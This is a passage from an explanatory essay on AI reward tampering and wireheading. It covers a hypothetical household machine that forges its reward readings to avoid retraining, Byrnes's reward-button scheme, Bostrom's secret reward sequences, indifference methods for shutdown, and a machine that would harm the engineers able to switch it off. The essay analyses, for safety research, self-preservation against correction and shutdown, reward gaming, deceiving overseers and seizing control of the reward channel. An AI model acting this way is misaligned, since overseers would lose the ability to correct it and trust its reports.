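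The two sides may be closer than they seem, because even a machine that doesn't care about reward has a reason to control it. Rewards change what a machine does in future, so a machine that cares about keeping kitchens dry could lose that concern through further training. To prevent that, it would forge readings close to its recent average, so that the learning update changed almost nothing. A reward-seeking household machine would instead forge an approval every hour. An alarm for implausible readings would easily catch the reward-seeking machine but might never detect the one protecting its values.

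Cohen and colleagues argue that, given two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. Cohen applies this to machines that could withstand every human attempt to switch them off, and does not expect it of a merely human-level machine. A machine could carry out the household forgery, which requires fooling only one person and one headset, long before it could compete with humanity for energy. A practical threat to a brain-based reward may therefore arrive much earlier than that catastrophe.

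### A reward button that works for a while

If tampering becomes practical only at some level of capability, a reward that the machine cares about might be useful until the machine reaches that level. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes imagines programmers who connect the reward of a human-level planning machine to a physical button, then press it a few times while the machine watches. He expects the machine to want further presses much as an addict wants a drug. People could then offer to press the button in return for work.

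In one example, the owner gives the machine $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand. The owner does not have to understand how the machine made the money. The arrangement works as long as the machine cannot steal the button, manipulate the owner or send copies of itself elsewhere. Byrnes admits it is hard to believe that a machine able to earn $1 billion by itself could do none of these things. He calls the plan terrible, but discusses it because he expects people to be tempted by it.

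Byrnes also considers using the button to buy time, by asking the machine for a better way to align AI. The machine might produce a convincing plan that does not work, or it might find taking the button easier than solving the problem. He thinks the second is likely. Having two copies of the machine criticise each other's plans would help less than it seems, because both would gain from getting control of their buttons.

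Better security could extend the useful period. Byrnes quotes a suggestion from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people reward the machine with secret number sequences they generated before building it. The machine cannot forge a sequence, and people can destroy the remaining ones if it tries to steal them. The first sequence gives the machine 99% of the maximum it can ever achieve, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next sequence, rebelling carries at least a 2% risk, and a machine that loses one sequence loses them all. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum and rebellion at most 0.98, so the machine cooperates, but by a very small margin.

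Byrnes considers this only slightly better than a button on the wall. Bostrom's version requires designers to give a trained machine a final goal of their choice, which they cannot simply do. Bostrom adds that the machine might not trust people to keep rewarding it. If it thinks they are likely to lose interest or change the terms, rebelling may be less risky than cooperating.

A headset lacks the features that made Byrnes's reward-button plan useful even for a while. A person can wait a year to press a button while lawyers investigate, but an error-related potential appears within about a second, before anyone has checked the facts. Even if designers delayed the reward, it would still depend on that first reaction. People can also choose not to press a button, but a brain response is involuntary, so wearers who have come to distrust a machine cannot withhold approval if its actions still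 please them.

### Why most people decline to wirehead

Most people know that drugs can produce intense pleasure, but most do not organise their lives around them. Critics of the wireheading argument infer that intelligence and knowledge of a shortcut are not enough to make an agent take it. If they are right, tampering may not become inevitable at any level of capability.

One reply is that drugs have bad effects that people also care about, such as hangovers, illness and trouble at work. The household machine's reward is a single number, and forging that number does nothing to lower the reward unless people catch the machine.

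A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that addicts often wish to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes attributes this to people's many other drives. In his plan, the programmers would turn off the machine's competing motives before introducing the button, and he compares the result to depression, in which everything else has lost its appeal. The commenter still doubts that a machine would keep wanting button presses as it became more intelligent, because it might treat the craving as foreign to its other goals and remove it, or come to want something that merely resembles a press. Byrnes agrees that it is hard to predict how a learned motive will extend to new situations.

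The human example therefore seems to show that resistance is possible, but not that a particular machine will have it. A pure reward maximiser lacks the competing concerns that protect most people. Language models may be closer to the human case, because they acquire many habits from text before anyone rewards them. Developers also commonly penalise them during reward training for moving too far from their original behaviour. But this penalty limits how fully a model pursues any reward, including the one its designers intended.

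Tampering also depends on access to the reward channel. Few people have an electrode in a rewarding part of the brain, but Portenoy's patient did, and at her worst she used it for whole days. The household machine has this kind of access all the time, because it handles its own reward channel every hour.

### Designs meant to work at any capability

Some researchers would rather remove the incentive to tamper than estimate when a machine becomes able to act on it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, argue that with a clear design principle, designers don't have to guess which agents are safe. Their example is a machine that evaluates its plans by today's reward function and so has no incentive to rewrite it. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) claims that a machine made indifferent to an event, such as people switching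 it off, would stay indifferent even if it became much more capable than people. The adjustment is simple enough to apply to a reward too complex for people to understand.

This is an advantage over locks and alarms, which a more capable machine can defeat. But the guarantees depend on assumptions about the world, and a more capable machine has more ways to make them false. A machine that uses today's decoder to judge plans still gains from pouring the wine, and it may find many subtler ways to do the same thing.

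The proofs also mostly describe the best policy for a given objective. Metoyer's agents failed to learn the best policy for their objective, which would have completed the task. A design can therefore be safe for an ideal agent and still go wrong in a weak one. Tests on weak machines would reveal some of these failures, but would provide little evidence about what a stronger machine might do.

Clark points out that even a machine devoted to people's welfare, though it would not destroy them, could still manage the few who are able to overrule it. Suppose it serves 10,000 customers and three engineers can switch it off. If it adds up everyone's welfare, the engineers' welfare makes up only 0.03% of the total, so it may accept harming them to prevent an interruption. If it served one wearer who was also its only overseer, harm to that person would count in full. However, a machine that expects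 oversight to correct its mistakes has its own reason to preserve that oversight.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that should become safer as it learns. It relies less and less on a human mentor, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Given one formal assumption, which the researchers also examined empirically, the agent eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there.

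The guarantee takes effect only once the agent has learned enough, so the risky period comes early. It also requires that outside intervention has no effect on the reward. The household machine does not meet this condition, because its reward passes through a person who lives in the house it runs. As its model of the world improved, the machine would predict more reliably that intervening changes the reward.
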